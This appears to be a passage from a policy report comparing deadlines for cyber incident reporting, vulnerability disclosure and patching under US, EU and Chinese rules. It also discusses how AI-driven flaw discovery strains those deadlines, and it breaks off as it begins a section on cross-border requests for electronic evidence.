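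CISA estimated in the proposal that it would receive more than 200,000 reports by 2033, or roughly 70 a day if reporting had begun in 2026. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden and a closer fit with other federal rules. The final text was not yet public in October, and the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that it was unclear how far CISA had changed the proposal.

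The case for a wide scope is that attackers reuse their methods. If criminals try a new technique on a food distributor in March and on a water company in April, a report from the distributor could protect the water company, but only if somebody at CISA connects the reports. The form the agency introduced in November 2026 should make this easier, because companies use it to describe the activity they saw in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Analysts can then compare attacks without interpreting free-text accounts.

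A high threshold can cause the opposite problem. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a commentary by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes a reporting standard for the North American power grid. In its first four years, the standard produced 16 reports, none of which met its definition of a reportable cyber security incident. It is unclear from this record whether no serious attacks occurred or the definition missed them. California's officials could soon face the same uncertainty about AI.

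### One incident, several reports

A company under attack may owe reports to several US agencies at once. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), 48 of them require companies to report incidents, and they come from 27 agencies. Fifteen of the 48 apply to financial services.

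GAO treated rules as potentially duplicative if they required the same type of report, so these counts don't measure how much duplication there is. The 15 financial rules, for example, cover different kinds of firms, including banks, credit unions and exchanges, so no company is likely to owe all 15 reports. GAO also acknowledges that it may have missed some regulations and that it used judgement to classify those it found.

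A hypothetical attack on a listed bank shows how the reporting deadlines differ. In this example, CIRCIA's rule is in effect, and the bank reasonably believes at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that a serious attack has occurred. At 6 p.m. that day, it determines that the attack meets the federal banking regulators' criteria. It pays a ransom at noon on 10 March and decides on 15 March that the incident matters to investors.

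| Report | Clock start | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Federal banking regulator | Determination, 1 March at 6 p.m. | 3 March at 6 a.m. |
| CISA, on the attack | Reasonable belief, 1 March at 9 a.m. | 4 March at 9 a.m. |
| CISA, on the ransom | Payment, 10 March at noon | 11 March at noon |
| Investors | Judgement of materiality, 15 March | 19 March |

The bank has four deadlines, each set by a different event, and each report needs different content. State laws and foreign regulators could add more. Participants in GAO's industry panels said this work takes time away from responding to the attack. Their complaint is plausible, but GAO selected the six members of its July 2026 panel from organisations that had already commented on the rules, and it did not measure the hours lost.

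CISA's proposal would let a company skip its report if it gives another agency substantially similar information in a similar time and that agency has an agreement with CISA. In a small example of this approach, power grid companies can already use one Department of Energy form for two sets of rules. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements.

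The record so far gives reason to doubt that agencies will align their reporting rules. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security recommended a model definition of a reportable incident and model triggers and timelines for reporting. GAO found that the department had not reported any progress on these recommendations by May 2026, and a forum where regulators discussed common rules had been inactive since late 2024. Starks (2026) reported in October, in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, that forthcoming rules would also give contractors 72 hours to report breaches. Adding CIRCIA's requirements without removing others would make the overlap worse.

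### The SEC's four business days

The SEC adopted its incident rule in July 2023, and the rule took effect for most listed companies that December. A company must announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The filing must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its material effects on the company. The company may leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response, and it must amend the filing later if any required information was not yet available.

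The deadline starts to run only when a company decides that investors would care about the attack. By then, the company may have detected the attack, contained it and informed other regulators. The SEC anticipated this and requires companies to make the judgement "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. Its examples of unreasonable delay include postponing a board committee's meeting beyond the time it would normally take to convene, and rewriting internal procedures to allow more time for the assessment. But the SEC sets no maximum number of days. In the bank's case, two weeks passed between the discovery and the judgement, and an outsider could not easily say whether this was too long.

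One exception lets the US Attorney General postpone a filing that would seriously endanger national security or public safety. AT&T learned on 19 April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Department of Justice twice approved a delay, and AT&T filed on 12 July, 84 days after learning of the theft.

### What companies have filed

Long delays do not seem typical among the companies that file. The law firm Paul Hastings examined 75 filings by 48 companies from roughly the first year, including some made under a voluntary category. It found that 78 per cent were filed within eight days of the incident's discovery, but fewer than 10 per cent described a material impact. The sample also cannot include companies that judged a serious incident immaterial and did not file. Because of when the rule starts the clock, those cases leave the most room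 for abuse.

Some companies filed before they had decided whether an incident was material. Microsoft detected a Russian state group in its corporate email on 12 January 2024 and filed a week later, reporting no material effect on its operations so far. UnitedHealth filed within about a day of discovering the ransomware attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare in February 2024. It blamed a suspected state-linked group and said it had not determined that the attack was likely to affect its finances materially. The attackers turned out to be criminals, and the attack cost the company about $3 billion that year. Investors learned of the attack quickly but could tell almost nothing about its size from the first filing.

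In May 2024 the head of the SEC division that reviews company filings asked companies to use the mandatory category only for incidents they had judged material, and to report others under a voluntary heading. Otherwise, investors might assume that every reported incident was material. The change made the mandatory filings more informative, but it also moved early, uncertain notices into a category with no deadline.

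Research from before the rule gives some support for requiring disclosure. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6 per cent for the withheld ones. Managers probably withheld the more severe attacks, so the gap does not measure a penalty for secrecy, but it does suggest that investors were missing information they would have used. The study does not address whether they need it within four days or 20.

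Public disclosure can also help attackers. In November 2023 a ransomware group complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it claimed to have attacked, had not filed a report. The rule was not yet in effect, but the complaint showed how criminals could use a deadline to pressure a victim. Five banking and securities associations cited this kind of extortion when they petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to withdraw the requirement. They also argued that a public filing can undermine the confidential reports companies make to other agencies.

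The dispute continued in April 2026, when a financial industry coalition appealed to the SEC, according to *Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (Weldon, 2026). The rule was still in force that summer, when members of GAO's panel listed its four-business-day deadline among those they had to meet.

Shortening the SEC's deadline would do little to contain attacks, because the reports go to investors, who cannot block an intruder or repair a server. Investors can sell shares or demand better security, and that prospect may make companies more careful. SEC staff mostly check the filings, and have written to companies asking for more detail or questioning their use of the mandatory category.

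### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's rule concerns products, so it requires the manufacturer to report, not the organisation under attack. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of connected hardware and software sold in the EU have had to report two kinds of event. The first is an actively exploited vulnerability. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the legal definition, which requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration that an attack would work is not enough. The second is a severe incident affecting the security of the product, such as an intruder gaining control of the server that sends out its updates.

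The Irish cybersecurity agency's guidance, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (NCSC Ireland, 2026), explains that an incident counts as severe if it harms a product's security or could do so. The state AI laws are narrower, making the theft of a model's weights reportable only after someone is hurt.

Reporting takes place in three stages:

- an early warning within 24 hours of awareness;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of awareness, with an initial assessment;
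- a final report, due 14 days after a fix or workaround is available for an exploited flaw, or one month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

The final report on a flaw is due two weeks after a corrective measure becomes available, so a manufacturer that takes six months to write a fix owes no final report until two weeks after that. A national team can ask for an interim report, but none is due unless it does. The Act's duty to handle flaws without delay applies only from December 2027.

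Each report goes to a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment, and normally to ENISA at the same time. That team must pass it without delay to its counterparts in every member state where the product is on sale, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. These teams can alert local users and look for the same attack on networks they monitor. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. If it fails to do so in good time, the teams may tell them directly, so the report can help users even when the manufacturer would rather not disclose the problem.

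The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, though they still have to report.

### The first three months

It is too early to tell whether the Act has reduced attacks. Final reports on the earliest severe incidents were not due until mid-October, and there is still little public evidence on the number and quality of reports. The Commission must assess the reporting platform by September 2028.

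On 3 September, eight days before the duty began, Brombach noted that the platform through which manufacturers must report was not yet available. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that it was running by 14 September. Companies don't have to register in advance, but creating an account with their first report adds a task to the first 24 hours. If the platform fails, they can alert the Irish agency by email, but they must file again on the platform once it is working again.

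Some advice to companies was also wrong. Reports of exploited flaws go to the authorities in confidence, but Brombach, writing for a security firm, told manufacturers that they must publish a report as soon as they learn of such a flaw. A company that followed this advice could have revealed an unfixed flaw to attackers who had not yet found it.

Flaws in shared components may produce many reports about the same problem. A manufacturer must report an exploited flaw in another company's component once it confirms that the flaw affects its own product, including older products still on sale. If attackers exploit a software library that 500 products contain, the teams could receive hundreds of early warnings in a few days. These would help show which products need attention if the teams can group them automatically. Otherwise, the teams could miss a report of an unrelated attack among them.

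### Unfixed flaws in government hands

The strongest criticism of the Act is that governments might misuse the reports. In October 2023, while legislators were negotiating the text, more than 50 security experts published an open letter against the 24-hour rule. Manufacturers can rarely repair a flaw in a day, so the reports would give dozens of government agencies a running list of products with unfixed flaws. An intelligence service could use the list for spying, and anyone who stole it could attack users across Europe. The experts also feared that manufacturers would be less willing to work with researchers if every discovery could lead to a government report.

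Legislators partly addressed this concern by requiring reports only for flaws that attackers already exploit, so at least one attacker knows of the flaw before any government does. This reduces the added risk but doesn't remove it, because a flaw that one spy agency has used against ten targets could do far more damage if a leak revealed it to criminal groups.

Staged reporting provides a second safeguard. In the early warning, the manufacturer has to report little more than that the flaw is being exploited and in which countries the product is sold, so it need not explain how the attack works. The 72-hour notification covers the general nature of the flaw, and the manufacturer must indicate how sensitive it considers the information. It gives a full technical account only in the final report, when users can already protect themselves.

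For cybersecurity reasons, the team that first receives a report can also delay sharing it with other countries. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes this as an option for exceptional circumstances, with conditions set out in a separate Commission regulation. In still rarer cases, the team can withhold the details from ENISA. During a delay, users in the other countries go without a warning that might have protected them.

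None of these safeguards prohibits a government from using a reported flaw for espionage. The experts had asked for such a ban. Without one, a manufacturer has to trust every country that receives its report, possibly all 27 member states.

### China's 48-hour rule

A Chinese rule illustrates the experts' concern. Since September 2021, it has required companies that make network products to report any flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it, even if nobody has exploited it. The rule also restricts companies and researchers from publishing details before a fix exists, and from sending unpublished details abroad to anyone except the product's maker. For a time, the ministry may therefore be one of the few parties outside the company that know of a flaw.

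In November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used in software around the world. The engineer reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j, as most security researchers would recommend. The following month the ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

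In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with bodies that include a regional bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The study shows that the intelligence service has access to the reports, but not that it has used a particular one in an attack.

The evidence of use is circumstantial. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese groups' increased use of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix, probably reflected the rule's first full year. Google's later counts do not show a steady rise, with seven zero-days attributed to Chinese state groups in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in 2024. These numbers are small and include only detected attacks, and Chinese groups were already finding zero-days before the rule existed. The rule may well have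 helped them, but the counts cannot show how much.

The EU's rule is much less dangerous than China's, mainly because it applies only to exploited flaws. Its deadline is shorter, but it exposes fewer secrets than China's rule, which applies to every flaw. An AI near miss resembles an unexploited flaw, since few people know how the safeguards failed and the developer may need weeks to fix them. An AI law could require developers to report a near miss within a few days, with details of how the safeguards failed left out of the first report.

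## Deadlines for fixing software flaws

The EU's reporting rule for exploited flaws sets no deadline for repairing them, but two other practices do. People who find flaws often give the software's maker a set number of days to write a fix before publishing the details. In the United States, CISA orders other federal agencies to install fixes by a set date. Neither kind of deadline carries a fine, but there is reasonable evidence that both have made repairs faster. AI now puts both under strain because it has sped up finding and exploiting flaws much more than fixing them.

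### The threat to publish

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder of a software flaw reports it privately to the maker and publishes it after an agreed or announced period. The period usually starts when the finder sends the report, so both sides can prove the start date. The maker doesn't have to agree to the deadline, and usually no law requires it to meet one. If it misses the deadline, publication reveals to customers that the product is unsafe and to attackers where the flaw is.

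CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passes researchers' reports of flaws to software makers. Since 2000, its policy has been to publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It can publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given software makers 90 days to fix a flaw since 2014. It later added a 14-day grace period for makers that were about to release a patch. From 2021 it also waited 30 days after a timely fix before publishing the details, so that users could install the update. Makers had seven days to fix flaws that were already under attack.

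Software makers need deadlines because they bear only part of the cost of delay. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a maker that chooses when to release a patch and a planner that chooses when to publish the flaw. In the model, the maker typically patches later than is best for society, and the planner can correct this by shortening the time before publication. A longer period also doesn't always produce a better patch in the model.

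The threat of publishing a flaw can give the software's maker a financial reason to fix it sooner. In a hypothetical case, attacks through an unfixed flaw cost users $10,000 a day and the maker $1,000 a day in lost business. Finishing the patch 30 days sooner would save users $300,000, but it would save the maker only $30,000 and cost it $100,000 in engineers' time, so the maker does not hurry. If publication would multiply the attacks by five, the maker would lose $150,000 over those 30 days, more than the cost of finishing the patch sooner.

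Users gain from the threat of publication as long as the maker fixes the flaw in time. If the maker misses the deadline, users lose $50,000 a day instead of $10,000. A publication deadline therefore works best when the finder never has to publish an unfixed flaw, but makers will take the deadline seriously only if they believe the finder would publish one.

Project Zero showed early on that it would enforce its deadline. In January 2015 it published a flaw in Windows 8.1 two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained publicly that this could harm customers. The following month, Project Zero introduced its grace period, which would have covered the two-day delay.

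### Whether the threat speeds up repairs

The best-known evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). The study combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public source of information on flaws. It estimated that once a flaw was public, the chance that its maker would release a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times.

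If a maker has a 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch each day, it will take 69 days to fix half of its flaws. If the chance is 2.5 per cent, it will take about 28 days.

The study mainly measured what makers did after publication, while a deadline is meant to make them act before it. Finders also don't choose at random which flaws to publish early, and statistical controls may not remove all of the resulting bias. But makers responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC did not disclose, which suggests that a coordinator with a known policy adds some pressure of its own.

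In *A Walk Through Project Zero Metrics* (2022), Ryan Schoen reported that software makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero sent them in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Only one flaw that year missed both the deadline and the grace period, though 14 per cent needed the grace period. From 2019 to 2021, average fix times ranged from 25 days for the Linux kernel to 109 for Oracle, with Microsoft at 83.

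The data include no comparison group, and makers may have become faster for other reasons, such as automated testing. Most of the flaws were also in products of large companies with full-time security teams. Still, Microsoft averaged 83 days against a limit of 90, which suggests that it plans around the deadline.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of early public notice. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the maker, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline ends, but no technical details. The notice is mainly for companies that build the affected component into their own products. They often start work only once the original maker has a patch, and users of their products stay exposed in the meantime.

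The maker also faces public pressure from the first week, which may suit a large company better than a volunteer project. In late 2025 the volunteers who maintain FFmpeg, a video library used in many products, complained after a Google AI tool reported a flaw in their code for playing video from a 1990s computer game. They argued that a company with Google's resources should send a patch or money with the report. FFmpeg fixed the flaw, but volunteers have no sales to lose, so the threat to publish gives them more work without the means to do it.

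### Whether publication helps attackers

Critics object that publication deadlines give attack instructions to criminals who would never have found the flaw themselves. The evidence partly supports this. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) searched data from 11 million computers for attacks that had begun before the flaw became public, and found that the volume of attacks on a flaw rose by as much as 100,000 times after publication.

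The same study also supports the usual reply that secrecy protects users less than it seems to. The attacks it found had gone on for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed the flaw. During that time the victims could not defend themselves because they didn't know the flaw existed. Once a flaw is public, a user without a patch can at least switch off the affected feature or disconnect the system.

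The two findings concern different victims. Before publication, a few skilled attackers go after selected targets, and afterwards many less skilled ones attack anyone who hasn't updated. Publishing a flaw without a patch is therefore hard to defend as protection for that product's users. The case for it is that makers fix other flaws on time because they expect the finder to publish. In Project Zero's figures for 2021, one flaw became public unfixed after missing its deadline, and makers fixed the rest. That seems a good exchange, though it would be a poor one if half the flaws were still unfixed on day 90.

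### Orders to patch federal systems

Software patches work only once they are installed. Since 2015 the US Department of Homeland Security, and later CISA within it, has used binding directives to set deadlines for civilian federal agencies to install them. The first directive allowed 30 days to fix critical flaws in systems reachable from the internet. The department scanned the systems itself, so it didn't have to rely on agencies to report flaws or confirm that they had fixed them.

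GAO audited the directives in 2020. Over four years, agencies had fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 critical flaws within the 30 days, or 69 per cent. The rate reached 87 per cent in 2017 and then fell. Officials blamed the fall on the government shutdown of 2018–19. GAO concluded that the directives had often strengthened security, but it also found that the department did not consistently check agencies' claims that they had complied.

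A 2019 directive halved the deadline for fixing critical flaws to 15 days and allowed 30 days for the next most serious group. It also counted the days from when a scan first detected the flaw, rather than from when the agency received the report. An agency that missed the deadline had three working days to complete a plan explaining the delay and saying when it would fix the flaw.

In 2021 CISA changed which flaws it counted as urgent by starting a public list of those that attackers were known to be using. It gave agencies a due date for each, usually two weeks for newer flaws. CISA adds a flaw only when there is a clear action to take, such as installing an update, so agencies do not face a deadline for a repair that doesn't exist. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty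 for missing the dates.

CISA's list of flaws that federal agencies must fix by set dates seems to have sped up repairs. CISA reported in 2023 that agencies fixed listed flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on systems facing the internet. Listed flaws are more alarming, though, so agencies might have hurried without an order. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security from outside, made a better comparison in 2024. It found that federal agencies were over 50 per cent more likely to meet CISA's deadlines than organisations that could see the list but were not bound by it. Agencies may differ from these organisations in other ways, but a gap that large suggests that the order had some effect.

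### A deadline that most agencies missed

A directive of December 2024 did much worse. It required agencies to apply a set of secure settings to cloud services, such as email and shared documents, by 20 June 2025. In September 2026 the department's inspector general found that over 75 per cent of agencies had missed the deadline (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). *The Directive Was Binding. The Compliance Was Optional* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that, of 102 agencies, 86 per cent missed the deadline and 76 per cent were still not compliant eight months later.

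The inspector general pointed to CISA's lack of power to compel agencies. *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA's newest patching directive, calls such directives "compulsory", but CISA cannot fine an agency or switch off its systems. An agency head who ignores a directive risks criticism from auditors and Congress, and perhaps tougher negotiations over next year's budget.

Weak enforcement can't be the whole explanation, because the 2015 directive had no penalty either and agencies met its deadline more than two-thirds of the time. The tasks also differed, since one team can patch a server, while new settings for a whole agency's email can break things that thousands of people use, so someone has to test them first. A fixed deadline probably works better for a repair that people already know how to do than for a project of uncertain length. If so, giving CISA the power to punish agencies would have raised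 compliance with the cloud directive, but by less than its critics might expect.

### The 2026 patching directive

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced its single list with a broader test of risk. CISA (2026) described the new directive as requiring rapid repair of high-risk flaws while letting agencies put off lower-risk ones, and as combining the directives of 2019 and 2021. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, lists the four factors that decide how urgent a flaw is:

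- whether the affected system is exposed to the public internet;
- whether the flaw is on the list of those under attack;
- whether attackers could automate the attack;
- how much control a successful attack would give them.

Letting agencies delay less urgent fixes matters as much as requiring them to make urgent ones quickly. An agency with 1,000 open flaws and enough staff to fix 100 a week can't meet a two-week limit for all of them, and may spend the two weeks on the easiest ones if the flaws aren't ranked. A ranking lets it fix the 50 worst within days and leave the rest for routine updates.

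CISA linked the change to AI, citing both the growing number of flaws that AI uncovers and the shrinking time before attackers use them, Inside Privacy reported. Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, estimated that the average time between a patch and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. If attackers need only five days, an agency that takes the full two weeks to patch is exposed for nine days.

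The directive doesn't bind federal contractors, though agencies must check that their contracts let them comply. But FedRAMP is making matching requirements mandatory for cloud providers from 7 December 2026, and a provider that ignored them could put its access to federal customers at risk. CISA has no comparable leverage over agencies.

### Many flaws found and few fixed

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. Anthropic had used its models to find over 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software in six months, but its staff had managed to review only about 6,000 by hand.

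Much of this work is part of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Mythos model. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the results for open-source projects. In November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

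The repair rate depends heavily on which flaws are counted. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings in the ledger, which gives about 0.6 per cent. But that total includes findings that had not been reported to maintainers, who therefore could not fix them. Maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count of 629 fixed out of 5,087 reported, or 12 per cent.

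Even the higher figure may be too low. Anthropic updates its ledger in occasional batches, and VulnCheck itself found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger listed as fixed. The ledger also leaves out flaws that Glasswing participants such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked VulnCheck's criticism against the ledger and found the criticism only partly justified.

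Still, a rate of 12 per cent is far below what the large companies that Project Zero reported flaws to achieved within 90 days. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes. These were probably not the same kind of problem, but Anthropic has paid engineers, strong models and full control of its code, while many open-source maintainers work in their spare time.

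Maintainers also need time to check the reports, and the time they spend on those they reject could have gone into repairs. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that projects can opt into, sends findings to maintainers without human review. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of its reports. They had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine.

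A shorter deadline can't solve a shortage of people. If a project receives 50 valid reports a month and can fix ten, then in the long run about 40 of every 50 flaws will become public without a fix, whether the limit is 30 days or 90. The longer limit only postpones the first of these disclosures. Sending fewer reports, or including a working patch with each, would help such a project more than any change to the deadline.

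### Shorter limits for AI-found flaws

Two of the best-known finders nevertheless shortened their limits in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would cut the time between reporting a flaw and publishing it from 90 days to 60 on 2 February 2027, and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the limit to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, both applying to flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027.

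| Policy | Limit for a fix | Flaws under attack | Wait between patch and full details |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Can be shorter | No fixed period |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days, plus up to 14 in grace | 7 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero, new policy | 90 days, then 60, then 30 | Google's separate policy | None; details appear on the set date |
| Anthropic, reports sent before 2027 | 90 days | 7 days | 45 days |
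| Anthropic, reports sent from 2027 | 30 days if serious, otherwise 45 | 7 days | 30 days |

Keeping a flaw private for a long time makes sense if nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime, but AI makes it more likely that someone will. If other people find a share *p* of secret flaws within a year, at a steady rate, the chance that someone finds a particular one within *t* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/365). Ablon and Bogart (2017) put *p* at 5.7 per cent in the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, which gives a chance of 1.4 per cent over 90 days. If AI raised *p* to 50 per cent, the chance would be 16 per cent over 90 days and 5.5 per cent over 30.

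Nobody has published a good estimate of *p* for 2026. Anthropic reports more rediscovery but gives no rate. VulnCheck found that duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, and took this as a sign that others were finding the same flaws first. A jump that sudden could also mean Anthropic had only just started recording duplicates. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, so rediscovery by attackers may still be uncommon, or hard to detect.

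Under Project Zero's new policy, a maker that fixes a flaw quickly also gains more time for its users to update. Under the old policy, Project Zero would publish the details on day 35 if the maker released its fix on day 5, and on day 119 if the maker released it on day 89, so users had 30 days to update in both cases. Now it publishes the details on day 90 in both cases, which gives users 85 days after the earlier fix and one day after the later one. Silvanovich argues that the 30-day wait had already lost its value, because attackers with language models can work out the flaw from the patch almost at once.

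The fixed date is also practical, because Project Zero can no longer negotiate with the maker over whether each flaw counts as fixed. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. It will still say publicly if a flaw remains open, but that won't change the date. Exceptions remain for flaws under attack, flaws that are already public, makers that ask for publication, and rare cases such as serious hardware flaws.

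Project Zero chose a gradual timetable because software makers raised three objections when it consulted them. They said that cutting the deadline immediately would expose flaws they were not yet equipped to fix. It would also push engineers to work on flaws with a deadline before more severe flaws without one, and makers that saw no chance of meeting the deadline might stop trying. The last objection points to a weakness of any deadline, since one that is impossible to meet puts no more pressure on a maker than having none and still gives attackers the details of the flaw.

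The new policies differ on whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Anthropic gives software makers less time to fix serious flaws, and CISA tells agencies to leave minor ones for later. Silvanovich rejects severity as a guide to when to publish, because it affects how much damage an attacker can do but not how likely an attacker is to find the flaw. That is a fair point about likelihood, but a finder deciding when to publish should also consider the damage. The disagreement matters less in practice because Project Zero reports only flaws with a substantial impact.

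Anthropic has a credibility problem that Project Zero does not. It still has not published some serious flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago, and it has now given their maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have already outlasted a limit three times as long as the new one. Anthropic may have had good reason to hold back, since publishing many unfixed flaws at once could have done serious harm. But maintainers who have seen one deadline pass without consequences will have less reason to believe that the next one will be enforced.

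The company has tried to ease the burden in other ways. It includes a patch or workaround with its reports where it can, and it agrees on a pace before sending a project many of them. The new limits don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed. If a maintainer doesn't reply, the company will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. These measures address the shortage of people more directly than the shorter limit does.

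### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some flaws have no maker who could fix them within 30 or 90 days. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They do not regard the weaknesses as an immediate threat to the public.

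A 90-day limit depends on a maker receiving the report, a patch removing the flaw and users being able to install it. Here the only remedy is to replace the affected cryptographic methods with the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which are based on different mathematics. Every organisation that uses the old methods has to replace them itself, in browsers, bank cards, servers and equipment that may be decades old. A draft NIST plan from 2024 would have given them until 2035.

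Even the two companies that found the weaknesses need longer than 90 days to migrate their own systems. They have brought the migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. A 90-day limit counted from the joint statement would end on 5 March 2027, possibly almost four months before they finish. Counted from the discovery, which came in "recent months", the limit may already have passed. Publishing the methods on either date would help attackers exploit weaknesses that hardly anyone had removed.

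Existing disclosure policies can accommodate mathematical weaknesses. CERT/CC allows more time when a repair requires a new standard, and Anthropic promises to work out a separate timetable for flaws in a specification. The nearest precedent is probably Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. Project Zero reported them to chip makers in June 2017 and made an exception to its 90-day deadline. The details became public in January 2018, about seven months later. The chip makers and operating system companies could at least write updates that reduced the danger, which nobody can do for a mathematical weakness.

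However, the exception removes the pressure that makes disclosure deadlines work. The two companies now have no deadline for publishing anything, and outsiders cannot judge whether the secrecy has gone on too long. The companies consulted the US government about what to disclose and when, but its spies might find the weaknesses useful, even though other agencies want them fixed. Other researchers could also find the same weaknesses, since, according to the statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

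The companies could set a date for publishing less than the full methods. For instance, they could name the affected algorithms, which would let a hospital or a small bank decide which of its systems to replace first. But every rival laboratory would then know where to search, and capable models might need little more information than that. It would be safer to set deadlines for the migration itself, with one date for listing the systems that use the old algorithms, another for replacing the critical ones and a third for replacing the rest. That resembles CISA's cloud directive more than its patching orders, and most agencies missed the cloud deadline, so somebody would need the power to enforce the dates.

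## Deadlines for handing over electronic evidence across borders

A deadline is especially hard to enforce when the late party is a foreign state. Police in one country often need messages or account records that a company keeps in another, and the request traditionally goes through both governments. This process usually has no fixed time limit and can take most of a year. Newer rules either set deadlines for the foreign state or allow orders to be sent directly to the company, which may face a fine for ignoring them. Direct orders are much faster, but they can remove a foreign official's check on whether the request was legitimate.

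### How a request travels between two states

Mutual legal assistance is the formal process by which one state asks another to obtain evidence for it. Suppose a prosecutor in Brazil wants the messages of a suspected fraudster, and a company in California holds them. US law generally bars the company from giving message contents directly to a foreign government, so the request goes through six steps:

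1. The prosecutor sets out the facts, the suspected offence and the account's connection with it, and has the request translated.
2. Brazil's central authority, the office that handles such requests, checks it and sends it to the Office of International Affairs in the US Department of Justice.
3. The Office checks the request against the treaty and US law. Message contents require probable cause, a standard that may be unfamiliar to foreign prosecutors, so the Office may ask for more facts.
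4. A US prosecutor applies to a judge for a search warrant.
5. The company receives the warrant and gives the data to US officials.
6. The officials check that the data fall within the warrant and send them to Brazil's central authority, which passes them to the prosecutor.

Much of the delay arises at step 3. CSIS's *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements* reports that foreign requests overwhelmed the Office as American internet services spread, and that evidence sometimes arrived too late to help. The US government had to process these requests even when it had no need to be involved in the investigation.

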